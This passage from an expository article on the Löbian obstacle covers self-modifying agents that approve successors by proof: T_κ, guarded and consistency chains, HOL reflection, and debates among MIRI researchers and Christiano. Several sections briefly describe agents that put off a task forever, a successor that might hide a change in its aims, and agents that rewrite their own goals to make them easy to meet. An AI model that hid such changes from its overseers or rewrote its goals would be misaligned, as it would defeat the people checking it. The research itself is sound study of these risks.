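Replacing κ with 1 in a proof in T_κ gives a proof in PA+1. The special axioms then have the form "if T_κ proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with 0 in place of κ". PA+1 proves these axioms because PA proves that replacing κ with 0 turns every proof in T_κ into a proof in PA. The same argument shows that replacing κ with 2 gives a proof in PA+2, and so on.

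In the other direction, T_κ + "κ = n" proves every theorem of PA+n. For n = 1, this holds because T_κ contains PA and trusts its own proofs if κ > 0. For n = 2, suppose that PA+1 proves φ(x), where φ does not contain κ. Then T_κ proves "if κ > 0, then φ(x)". Trusting that proof with κ lowered by one gives "if κ−1 > 0, then φ(x)". Since κ−1 is 1, φ(x) follows. The same argument works for larger n.

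An agent that reasons in T_κ is therefore like an agent that is at some finite height in the ascending tower but does not know which. It can prove that if κ is above 0, all Goodstein sequences end, but it cannot prove that they end without that condition. Unlike the theories of the guarded chain, T_κ contains no false statement about the height.

### Löb's theorem and the unsound chains

T_κ does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because it proves its own soundness schema only for formulas without κ, and only on the condition that κ > 0. If it also proved that κ > 0, it would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent.

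Adding the condition κ > 0 as an axiom does not help. Let S be T_κ with this axiom. S proves the soundness of T_κ for formulas without κ, but not its own. If S proves such a formula φ, then T_κ proves "if κ > 0, then φ", and the soundness axiom turns this into "if κ−1 > 0, then φ". To get φ, S would have to prove κ > 1. This is the ascending tower in different notation, because a parent that assumes κ > 5 can approve only a child that assumes κ > 4 or less, so each generation again has one theory fewer.

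One could add all the axioms κ > 0, κ > 1, κ > 2 and so on at once. The resulting theory is consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them and a large enough κ satisfies those. But no ordinary number is above all ordinary numbers, so the theory has only nonstandard models. It also doesn't prove its own soundness, because it can prove that each of its proofs uses these axioms only up to some limit c, but not that κ−1 is above c.

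Every listable chain of theories in which each vouches for the next is unsound. This theorem does not apply to the sequence T_κ, T_κ, T_κ, ... because T_κ does not vouch for itself in the required sense. In T_κ, agent n can conclude that a theorem of the next theory is true, but only if κ is above 0.

### A parent and child with κ = 3

Suppose again that the goal is that no machine ever pulls a certain lever, and that time passes in whole steps. An agent that acts at time t takes an action only if it has found a proof in T_κ, within a fixed search limit, of this sentence:

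> If I take this action, no machine pulls the lever at any time up to t + κ.

The parent acts at time t and considers building a child that acts at time t+1 by the same rule. The rule requires the child to prove safety up to (t+1) + κ, which looks like one step more than the parent has to prove. The parent argues in T_κ:

1. If κ = 0, only the time up to t matters. The child has not acted yet, and the parent can check directly that building it does not pull the lever.
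2. If κ > 0 and the child takes some action, T_κ proves that after this action no machine pulls the lever up to (t+1) + κ.
3. By the axiom, this holds with κ−1 in place of κ. So no machine pulls the lever up to (t+1) + (κ−1), which is t + κ.
4. If the child takes no action, no machine pulls the lever.
5. So in every case, no machine pulls the lever up to t + κ.

The loss of one from κ exactly makes up for the step of time that has passed. If κ is 3 and the parent acts at time 10, it has to show safety up to time 13. The child acts at time 11, and the parent reads the child's κ as 2, so from the parent's point of view the child guarantees two further steps, up to time 13. If the child builds a grandchild, it lowers κ by one in the same way, and so on:

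| Time of action | κ from the first agent's point of view | The lever is safe up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 12 | 1 | 13 |
| 13 | 0 | 13 |

The first agent needs only the first two rows, because it relies on the child's conclusion for everything later. But each agent's proof holds for every κ. The child's proof covers the time up to 14 when κ is 3, and up to 1,011 when κ is 1,000. Since T_κ is true for every κ, a proof that an action is safe up to 10 + κ means that it is safe up to 10 + n for every number n, and therefore forever.

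The same theory serves every generation, so the descendants lose no theorems. They can use more mathematics than the theorems of T_κ about plain numbers suggest. Suppose a control program checks one number at each step and pulls the lever if that number codes a contradiction in PA. An agent that reasons in PA cannot prove the program safe for ever, since that amounts to proving PA consistent. An agent that uses T_κ can approve the program. If κ is 0, the agent has to check only the first number, and if κ is above 0, it can prove PA consistent. The agent can use stronger theories to rule out dangers that are further off. If the program looks for a contradiction in PA+5, for example, the agent checks the first six numbers by calculation and relies on the consistency of PA+5 only when κ is at least 6.

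### Pressing the button

The agents that had to press a button put it off for ever because each could prove that a later one would press it. In a version that uses T_κ, the agent in charge at time t leaves the button alone only if T_κ proves that, if it waits, some agent will press the button by time t + κ.

If κ is above 0, the next agent either presses at time t+1, which meets the deadline of t + κ, or has a proof that some agent will press by (t+1) + κ. Lowering κ by 1 turns this bound into t + κ, so the usual argument for waiting holds. If κ is 0, the deadline is t itself, and an agent that leaves the button alone at time t misses it, whatever its successors do. T_κ is true when κ is 0, so it does not prove that leaving the button alone meets the deadline, and the agent presses.

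The agents also behave sensibly under the original rule, which had no deadline. Under that rule, an agent leaves the button alone if T_κ proves that some later agent will press it. The statement "some later agent will press it" does not contain κ, so if T_κ proves it, PA does too, and it is true. So whenever an agent leaves the button alone, a later agent does press it. In the idealized version, where an agent presses only if no proof exists, a later press implies that T_κ fails to prove something, and hence that PA is consistent. PA does not prove its own consistency, so the first agent finds no proof and presses.

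Fallenstein and Soares also observed that an agent reasoning in ZFC cannot justify leaving the button to its future self, so it presses the button. They describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. T_κ meets this requirement because an agent must be able to justify its choice even when κ is 0.

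The deadline can be too early, though. If the button is three steps away, no action can get it pressed by time t, so when κ is 0, T_κ does not prove that any particular action meets the deadline. The designer would have to allow a fixed delay, say by asking for a press by time t + 3 + κ. When κ is 0, the agent cannot rely on its child's later proofs, so it must be able to establish without them that someone will press the button within three steps.

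Agents that compare gains need a rule for what happens after time t + κ. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent whose expected utility is a sum over future steps, weighted so that the total stays finite. To approve an action, the agent proves that for every T, the utility up to step T plus the most that all later steps could add is at least the fallback's total. They proposed this rule for Fallenstein's chain of consistency statements, but it also works for T_κ if κ replaces T. If the child proves the inequality for its own action and fallback, the parent can use it with κ−1 in place of κ, because the child starts one step later and both periods end at the same time. Adding the utility of the first step gives the parent's inequality, provided that switching to the child's fallback is at least as good as keeping the parent's own.

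This rule gives full credit for the unseen future, so an agent can accept a loss today for a possible gain later. That credit is dangerous if the goal is only that the button gets pressed eventually, no matter when. A later press could always still earn the full reward, so the rule permits waiting at every step and no agent ever presses the button. No theorem of T_κ is false here. The fault is in the rule, and the agents avoid it only if waiting loses some reward. If each step with the button pressed earns a reward, then waiting loses the first step's reward, even with full credit afterwards, so the rule requires a press now.

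### What κ means to the agent

T_κ is hard to interpret as a set of beliefs. The designers know that the theory is true for every value of κ, and they rely on this to conclude that the machines are safe forever. The agent reasons about κ as one number, but it has no way to find out which number, and nothing in the world corresponds to it. If the agent examined its own program, it would find a proof checker that works the same way for every κ, and no sign of a countdown. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used T_κ to show that a theory can approve a successor with the same theory, not to describe the beliefs of a realistic agent.

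The designers can prove that the axioms of T_κ are true for every κ, but the agent cannot use this proof. Suppose it could infer from "T_κ proves φ" that φ holds for every value of κ. Applied to the sentence "0 = 1", which does not contain κ, this inference would give the consistency of T_κ unconditionally, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the theory would then be inconsistent.

A designer might try to let the agent know that κ is large. Suppose that each agent has a device that answers questions of the form "is κ above n?" and always says yes, and that the agent may assume whatever the device confirms. The parent lowers κ when it reads the child's proofs, so the child has to take the same answers to be about κ+1. With this adjustment, each agent can approve the next. But the agents now put off the button again:

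1. The first agent asks whether κ is above 0, hears yes, and assumes it.
2. If the second agent leaves the button alone, it does so on the strength of some confirmed assumption and a proof that, under this assumption, a later agent will press.
3. According to the first agent's theory, the device confirms only what is true, so the assumption holds, and because κ is above 0, the conclusion does too.
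4. So a later agent will press, and the first agent leaves the button alone.

Every later agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses. The agents' false belief is about the device. Whatever ordinary number κ names, the device is wrong from some question on, but according to their theory it would then answer no.

The agent's trust also depends on when the other prover acts. Suppose an agent at time t meets a machine that is not its child but also uses T_κ. The agent learns, without seeing the proof, that the machine has proved at time t that a bridge is safe up to time t + κ. The agent can conclude only that the bridge is safe up to t + κ − 1, and only if κ is above 0. For statements that do not mention κ, such as a theorem about prime numbers, it can accept the machine's result only if κ is above 0.

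Löb's theorem makes a gap of this kind unavoidable between identical provers that act at the same time. The parent avoids it only because the child acts one step later. If a machine rewrote itself more than once within a single step, the parent's argument would fail at the second rewrite, because κ would drop while the deadline did not change. The designer can fix this by counting rewrites as well as time.

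### An implementation that counts updates

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a related method in a working proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. HOL is higher-order logic, which several proof assistants use and which has variables for functions and sets as well as numbers. The paper's example is an operating system that can replace itself with a new version but must never overwrite a certain file.

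A cautious system accepts an update only with a proof that the new version will behave safely until its own next update, and also checks that the update mechanism is unchanged. The designers then need to show only once that the proof checker's logic is sound. If an update may change the update mechanism itself, the system must require a proof that the new version and every update it might later accept are safe. To show that such a proof is enough, the designers need a soundness principle that they can apply again inside the new version's proof.

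Fallenstein and Kumar first derive a principle that works only once, assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size that one cannot reach from smaller sizes, either by taking the set of all subsets or by joining together a smaller number of smaller sets. Under this assumption, HOL can build a model of its own logic inside itself. HOL proves that every theorem of this inner copy is true in all its models. But φ might mean something different in the model from what it means outside, so for each given φ, Fallenstein and Kumar's program builds a model in which the symbols of φ have their outside meaning, and then concludes φ.

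This cannot be repeated as it stands, because the proofs inside may use only the ordinary axioms of HOL, while the argument outside also uses the inaccessible cardinal. If the proofs inside may assume one inaccessible cardinal, the argument outside has to assume two. In general, if the argument outside assumes n+1 of them, the proofs inside may assume n.

To get round this, the authors treat the number as a variable, as Fallenstein had done with κ. Let L(t) say that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. For every version v of the system, they prove:

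> If HOL proves "for every t, if L(t), then v is safe for t updates", then for every t, if L(t+1), then v is safe for t updates.

Here "safe for t updates" means that v, and any versions it accepts, behave safely through t updates. The first system, v_0, accepts a new version only with a proof of the sentence in quotation marks. The designers can then verify v_0 as follows:

1. They check v_0 apart from its updates, which shows that it is safe for 0 updates.
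2. It is safe for t+1 updates if every version that it accepts is safe for t updates.
3. By the principle, if L(t+1), then every version that it accepts is safe for t updates.
4. So if L(t+1), then v_0 is safe for t+1 updates. With line 1, this gives: for every t, if L(t), then v_0 is safe for t updates.

The conclusion has the same form as the proof that v_0 requires of its successors, so a successor can keep the same mechanism and verify it in the same way. Each update uses up one inaccessible cardinal and leaves one fewer update to guarantee. Because t counts updates and not hours, the speed of updating does not matter. The authors call the method model polymorphism because the proof may build a slightly different model for each t.

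To conclude unconditionally that v_0 is safe, the designers must accept L(t) for every t. The existence of an inaccessible cardinal with infinitely many others below it would be enough. Fallenstein and Kumar mention the much stronger assumption, common among set theorists, that a Mahlo cardinal exists. T_κ over PA needs a far weaker assumption, since its soundness proof relies only on the truth of PA. HOL needs more because its statements can concern functions and sets of every type, and interpreting them all requires a large enough universe of sets.

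MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the project was partly a test of whether theory alone gives a fair idea of the engineering difficulties, and that the most important surprise came from HOL's polymorphism. A single HOL constant can apply to infinitely many types, as "the length of a list" does, so the program cannot fix the meaning of every instance one by one. It fixes the meanings of only the finitely many instances that occur in φ, and labels each type so that no two get mixed up. This part took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof.

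Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the soundness principle but left a self-modifying system that uses it to future work, and MIRI named toy agents inside a HOL proof assistant as the next goal. They compare their approach with Milawa, a theorem prover that can replace its own proof checker. Milawa accepts a new checker if there is a proof that the new one accepts only sentences the old one could already prove. This is enough for a prover that only lists theorems of one fixed logic. An agent also needs those theorems to be true, so Löb's theorem would still be an obstacle. Fallenstein and Kumar's approach would instead require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, which would let the new checker prove more than the old one.

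### Theories that prove their own consistency

T_κ keeps all of PA but gives up unconditional trust. The logician Dan Willard instead gave up some arithmetic, which produced consistent theories that prove their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem does not apply to them because they do not prove that any two numbers have a product.

Willard's theories use subtraction and division as their basic operations. They can express "x times y is z" using division, and they can verify that 6 times 2 is 12, but they do not prove that such a z exists for every x and y. This matters because repeated multiplication makes numbers grow very fast. Starting from 2, n squarings give a number with more than 2^n binary digits, while n doublings add only n digits. With multiplication, a short proof can therefore establish the existence of numbers with far more digits than the proof has symbols, and Gödel's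 argument depends on growth of this kind.

Whether such a theory can prove its own consistency also depends on what counts as a proof. If it proves that any two numbers have a sum, it can prove its consistency only for restricted proof methods, such as semantic tableaux, which do not allow one to prove a lemma and then use it freely. To prove its consistency for ordinary proofs, it must not prove that any two numbers have a sum, either. Neither kind of theory proves its own full soundness schema, although Willard found a weaker principle that some of them prove.

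A line of agents might use one such theory, with no κ or countdown, for goals that forbid an outcome, where a parent has to prove consistency. The parent would have to show, within the theory's weak arithmetic, that consistency for the restricted proofs is enough to make the child's conclusions true. The agents would also be poor at judging programs. They could not prove that a program which takes x times x steps on input x finishes for every x, because that would require the product to exist. An agent with T_κ can prove this easily, since the proof goes through in PA.

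## Whether the false theorems would harm a real machine

Every theory in the guarded chain proves that ZF is inconsistent. A machine that reasoned in such a theory would be wrong about ZF but might never have to act on the error. It might also not need an endless chain of theories, or even proofs.

### Betting on a contradiction

The guarded theories are consistent, so they give the correct result for every finite calculation, and when they prove that some checkable event never happens, it never does. T_0 proves the false statement that a search for a contradiction in ZF will succeed, but it never proves that the search will succeed by any given date. This error can harm the machine only if the machine risks something on the search succeeding with no time limit.

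Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays $100 on the day a certain program finds a contradiction in ZF. T_0 proves that this day will come, so a machine that does not mind waiting buys the ticket. The best defence of the purchase is that nobody can show it was a mistake. On any given day, the ticket has not paid yet. Proving that it never will would require proving that ZF is consistent, and nothing the machine observes will settle that.

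But the machine has lost the dollar whether or not anyone can prove that it wasted it. The designers' own assumptions also imply that the ticket is worthless, because they counted on each theory to vouch for the next without end, which is true only if ZF is consistent.

The defence is stronger if the machine gives less weight to later outcomes. Suppose it halves the value of a payment for each year of delay. The ticket is then worth its price only if it pays within about six and a half years. The claim that it will is false and concerns a finite calculation, so T_0 does not prove it. The machine therefore has no proof in favour of buying and keeps its dollar.

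The same holds for any machine that compares the expected utility of an action with that of a fallback, if a computer can approximate both, because its conclusions are then Π1 statements. Every action the machine approves in T_0 really is at least as good as the fallback, whatever else T_0 proves. The false theorems can mislead the machine only if its goal gives substantial weight to events however late they come. Discounting later events usually makes the utilities computable, because the distant future then adds too little to matter.

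Whether people want machines with such goals depends on their values. Someone might think that a civilization flourishing for any finite time, however long, is not nearly as good as one flourishing forever. A machine that discounted the future would treat a long enough finite time as nearly as good.

Even for discounted goals, a designer has little reason to choose the guarded chain. Fallenstein's chain of consistency statements lets an agent approve successors for the same Π1 goals, and its theories prove nothing false. The guarded theories prove more mathematics, such as Goodstein's theorem, but a designer who needs those results can build the consistency chain on a sound theory stronger than PA.

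### Planning for the end of the line

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff themselves rejected the guarded chain for use in a machine, because the machine would plan on the assumption that its line of successors ends at generation b, where b is the number of the first supposed contradiction in ZF.

Such a plan can go wrong on the first day. Suppose a machine must choose between two factories and wants as much total output as possible, with no discount for delay. Factory A makes two tonnes a day, but its control machine wears out every night, and each one must approve its replacement by proving that the replacement's theory is consistent. Factory B makes one tonne a day and never needs a new machine. T_0 proves that factory A will stop after generation b and that B will eventually overtake it, so the machine chooses B. If ZF is consistent, A would have run for ever, and the machine loses a tonne of output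 every day from the start.

T_0 does not prove that factory A will have stopped by any particular date. The machine chooses wrongly because it adds up output over all time, and one that discounted future output heavily enough would choose A.

The agents that keep leaving the button to a successor fail in the same way, even though they face no choice between long-term plans. They lose, at ordinary times, what pressing it would have given them.

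This case tests the defence that a harmful situation would also reveal ZF's consistency. If PA is consistent, the button stays unpressed for ever exactly when ZF is consistent. A contradiction in ZF at b would turn the chain into a finite tower, and some agent on that tower would press the button. The defence is therefore right that a proof of the harm would also prove ZF consistent. But no agent on the line ever has that proof, and the button still stays unpressed.

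A penalty for delay stops these agents from putting off the button press forever, as it does for agents that use T_κ. If an agent thinks there is a small chance that its successor will break down before pressing it, the agent will also do better to press now, unless waiting has some benefit.

### A tower of 10^20 theories

A designer could avoid false theorems altogether by giving up the endless chain. A machine that rewrites itself 1,000 times a second for a billion years makes about 3 × 10^19 rewrites. If it starts with T+10^20 on the ascending tower over a sound theory T, and each rewrite uses up one level, more than two thirds of the levels will remain. The number 10^20 takes only 67 binary digits to store. The number of levels needed depends only on the longest line of descent, so the machine can also build any number of copies side by side.

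When the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess MIRI's work, one suggested that it would be enough to add reflection axioms repeatedly, which would allow any finite depth of successors. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) granted that finite approaches help "in a sense". But he wrote that MIRI took the failure as a symptom of something missing in the best models of abstract reasoning, and that treating the symptom would not provide the missing piece. MIRI was not imagining arithmetical agents that it wanted to run while refusing to pick a big number for the depth.

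This reply concedes that a tall finite tower would be enough in practice for a machine that acts only on proofs, if somebody built one. The machine's reasoning would still have a gap. A machine at T+10^20 can prove that T+(10^20 − 1) is sound, but it cannot prove the same of its own theory, although anyone who accepts that one is sound has the same grounds for accepting that the other is. The designers trust every level because each step adds only true axioms to a true theory, but no machine on the tower can use that reason for its own level.

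Because of this gap, a machine can accept unseen proofs only from machines at lower levels, so a group of equals would have to exchange full proofs or agree on a ranking. A machine also has to treat every change to its program as a generation unless it can justify the change in some other way. The reviewer suggested doing so with a modular machine that improves some components while preserving relatively weak properties of them. Soares answered that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help.

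A finite tower does not cure procrastination in any useful sense either. A commenter under the forum post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* argued that the button always gets pressed if the line of agents ends, whether because the universe is finite or because the first agent designed it to end, and asked whether the failure could arise in any finite, real-life setting. The argument is correct, and on a tower of height 10^20 the theorem that somebody will press is true. But only the last agent presses, as on the tower of four agents. If the agents succeed one another 1,000 times a second, the last one takes over after 10^17 seconds, so the button gets pressed after about 3.2 billion years.

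All the theories on that tower are sound, which protects the agents from waiting forever. But the rule that allows them to wait is also part of the problem, so the designer has to change the goal or the rule no matter which theories the machine uses.

### Reasoning only about a finite universe

A more radical proposal also drops PA. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, starts from the physical estimate that the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information. Such a universe allows only finitely many environments, histories and agent programs. A theory about them can replace "for all x" with a finite list of cases, which reduces every question to propositional logic. The theory is consistent, complete and decidable, so a computer could in principle settle every question in it. Hibbard suggests that agents could use it to avoid the difficulties that Löb's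 theorem causes for PA.

The theory even proves the trust step, "If the child has a proof of φ that fits into the universe, then φ is true", because this is a statement about finitely many texts and the theory can decide it. The difficulty is the length of the proof. A universe of 10^120 bits has up to 2^(10^120) possible states, and a list with one entry for each state would not fit into it, so the parent needs a far shorter argument.

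In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. Suppose a theory proves that, for every large enough k, φ(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. If f grows fast enough, the theory also proves that φ(k) is true for every large enough k. For any fixed limit, PA can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof within that limit, by checking every text up to that length. But a theory can prove this for ever longer proofs in one general argument only if it can already prove the statements themselves.

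Hibbard considers inaccurate models of the environment, and limits on memory and real-time speed, more serious problems for agents than the logical ones. The limits on memory and speed are also why a parent has to trust proofs it has not seen, so his finite theory does little to remove that need.

### Agents that are uncertain

Stuart Armstrong's objection of 2013 concerns agents that give statements probabilities. Let P be a system's own probability function, which the system can also reason about. A probabilistic Löb's theorem would say that if the system proves "if P(φ) is at least 90 percent, then φ", then it proves φ. Armstrong refuted this with "0 = 1" in place of φ:

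1. The system proves that 0 is not 1. It can therefore also prove that it gives "0 is not 1" a probability above 90 percent.
2. It knows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. So it proves that P(0 = 1) is below 10 percent.
3. The condition "P(0 = 1) is at least 90 percent" is therefore refutable, and a refutable condition implies anything. So the system proves "if P(0 = 1) is at least 90 percent, then 0 = 1".
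4. The system does not prove 0 = 1.

The argument fails in PA at the second line. PA proves that 0 is not 1, and proves that it proves this, but it cannot prove that it does not also prove 0 = 1, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. The probabilistic system can take this step because it can use the fact that its probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to 1.

The drawback is that the system is slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. If P(φ) is at least 90 percent, the system can be sure only that it is at least any given figure below 90, such as 89.99 percent. Armstrong found that if the system knew the exact bound, the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem would go through.

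The argument removes an obstacle but does not provide an agent. He had in mind the system by Christiano and colleagues, whose probabilities are not computable. Yudkowsky warned in his post announcing that system, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved. Building an agent would still require a version of the system that a computer can run, and a demonstration that a self-modifying agent can use it.

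Demski and colleagues took the first steps towards such a demonstration in 2025, for agents that maximize expected utility. They ask when an agent would want to change its own later decisions. A policy assigns an action to each observation, and some actions rewrite parts of the policy. Each of these has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but rewrites nothing. For example, a robot might only pretend to solder its own circuits. The first theorem assumes fairness, meaning that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once then never strictly prefers one that rewrites itself, because some policy without rewriting does equally well.

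The proof is easy because one big computation fixes all the decisions in advance, so the agent never has to trust a decision it cannot foresee. Demski and colleagues call the result "not very satisfying" for this reason.

The second theorem concerns an agent that chooses one action at a time while uncertain about its other choices. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and it forgets the first press. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. If it expects its other press to be red, it will press red too, and it would gain by rewriting itself to press green. To rule this out, the theorem adds the assumption that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each single action in that policy also looks at least as good to the agent. Under both assumptions, the agent never strictly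 prefers a rewriting action.

Demski and colleagues object that the conclusion follows almost entirely from the second assumption, since the agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes that it believes its own decisions are good. They then propose a more modest assumption about two decisions at a time, that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the second decision to its later calculation as by fixing the best-looking action now. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows this assumption to fail by a small amount. The error carries over to the conclusion without growing, so an agent that misjudges its later choices by at most ε expects to gain at most ε by rewriting itself. For the agent to keep its design in the long run, the error has to shrink to zero as it learns, and at the same rate for all the decisions that it might rewrite.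 The follow-up does not guarantee that this happens.

All these theorems compare options by the agent's own beliefs. If an agent wrongly believes that its line of successors will end, they give it no reason to drop the belief or to rewrite the part of itself that acts on it. "Does not strictly prefer" also allows a rewrite that the agent considers equally good.

A related condition concerns goals. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the results of a rewrite and judges them by its present utility function. An agent that judged them by the utility function it would have afterward could gain by giving itself goals that are easy to meet.

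### Disputes about whether the problem would arise

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect the difficulty to prevent anyone from building AI. In their abstract, reprinted in Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they describe the methods as ways around the obstacle that only partly address the underlying puzzles, and they call the extension to expected utility "very crude".

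Critics in online discussions of the draft doubted that the difficulty would even slow anyone down, comparing it with program verification. No program can decide for every other program whether it halts, yet engineers routinely prove that particular programs do, because they write programs that are easy to analyse. A machine could likewise choose successors that it can analyse. It might divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every move between groups that the successor could cause, and check the resulting diagram.

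Defenders replied that the obstacle has nothing to do with programs that are hard to analyse. A parent may be able to analyse its child in detail, but it cannot analyse its millionth descendant, which a far more capable machine will design on principles the parent doesn't know. The parent has to argue that the descendant will be safe because every machine in the line approves only safe successors, and each link in this argument uses the trust step. When critics asked for a concrete system that had failed in this way, defenders could offer only toy models, since nobody could write down a self-improving general AI.

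The dispute then depended on how many changes such a machine would make. The defenders imagined a computer copy of a human mind that tries to become much more intelligent through billions of small changes, using only careful human judgement. They expected it either to end up with different values or to stop because it could not be sure enough of each change. Arithmetic supports them if the changes go wrong independently, since a billion changes with a one-in-a-million risk each would produce about a thousand errors.

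Christiano disputed the number in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay on the Arbital site. Ten improvements of 30 percent each multiply a system's efficiency by more than 13. He argues that by then the system has far outgrown the work that made its early versions trustworthy, so only "tens" of changes matter. The system can save small changes until they add up to 30 percent, which he estimates slows progress by less than a quarter. If he is right, a tower with a hundred levels would be enough, and at the same one-in-a-million risk per change, the chance that any of ten changes goes wrong is about one in 100,000. Each change would be larger, though, and could carry more risk. Christiano answers that the many small parts of a change tend to fail together, so a large change need not be much riskier than a small one.

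He also thinks that the trust step requires the wrong kind of trust. People have no axiom that whatever they believe is true. They trust themselves as far as experience supports it, and they treat their earlier judgements as evidence, which new considerations can overturn. An AI that reasons as well as people do would judge a successor the same way, and would either solve the problem itself or know when to be cautious.

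Fallenstein, of MIRI, wrote in *Trustworthy automated philosophy* that Christiano's arguments, together with discussions with Yudkowsky and Soares, had prompted a significant change of view. The discussion under that post also covers changes that need no general trust. A machine can replace its proof verifier under Milawa's condition, that the new verifier accept only what the old one could prove, without proving anything about later replacements. Replacing a sorting routine with a faster one is even simpler. But neither case covers a child that reasons in new ways.

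Soares agreed with many of the reviewers' related points, including that people probably won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and that probabilistic reasoners probably would not face analogous problems. But he did not accept that heuristic reasoning makes the subject irrelevant. He argued that if a heuristic approximates an ideal method that does not work, the approximation probably won't work well either. He also argued that arguments like Gödel's apply beyond systems based on logic. The probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues, which lets an agent put off a task for ever, is an example. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how hard it is to make a very capable AI serve human interests when nobody has a principled understanding of how it reasons.

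### Machines that test their successors

Most current self-improving systems skip the proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that rewrites its own program, takes its name from Schmidhuber's proof-based design, but it tests each new version on programming tasks and uses the scores to choose which versions to build on. Löb's theorem does not block such a system, because the system never has to prove that its successor's conclusions are true.

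Tests would not reveal the false theorems of the guarded chain, because a test checks a finite result after a finite time, and the theories are always right about such results. A test would show that nobody had pressed the button by Friday, but that is a failure only if the goal includes a deadline. The false theorems do harm when the goal has no time limit, and no test can show that such a goal has failed.

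A successor can pass every test and still behave differently in situations the tests do not cover. Christiano worries most about errors that leave a program working almost as intended but change what it aims at, because the new version might then hide the change. He thinks such errors are much easier to avoid than errors in general, and that the earlier version can watch the new one at work. Hibbard's agent also relies on experience. It records how well its past decisions turned out and learns how results improve with more computing power, much as one can predict a chess program's rating from how many moves ahead it searches. This lets it estimate an upgrade's value without working out in detail what the upgraded agent will do.

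Proof has progressed more slowly. Soares reported in 2016 that the project following up on Fallenstein and Kumar's implementation was going slowly because HOL itself needed further development.

A machine might also decline to build a more capable successor at all. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the familiar reasons for people to fear more capable AI systems apply equally to an AI considering whether to improve itself. The fear need not involve Löb's theorem, because the successor may have other goals or be impossible to control. Salib allows that some AIs may be able to improve themselves but unable to recognize the danger, and that others may know how to make a successor share their goals. An AI that fears its successors faces the same question as the parent in the register example, but choosing better axioms will not answer it.

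### Three kinds of goal

If a machine does act on proofs, the harm depends mainly on the form of its goal. The table shows whether a parent can approve a child that will find its own proofs later, and whether the parent's conclusion is then true. It assumes that ZF is consistent and that a computer can check what happens at any given time. Again, t is the time at which the parent acts.

| Goal | Guarded chain | Consistency chain | T_κ | Finite tower from T+10^20 |
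|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine ever pulls the lever | Yes, and the conclusion is true | Yes, and the conclusion is true | Yes, up to time t + κ; the designers can conclude "for ever" | Yes, and the conclusion is true, for up to 10^20 generations |
| Some machine presses the button at some time | Yes, but the conclusion can be false | No | Only with a deadline of t + κ plus a fixed delay | Yes, and the conclusion is true, but the press may come very late |
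| No machine pulls the lever for the next N steps | Yes, and the conclusion is true | Yes, and the conclusion is true | Yes; the designers can take κ to be N | Yes, and the conclusion is true, if the N steps include at most 10^20 rewrites |
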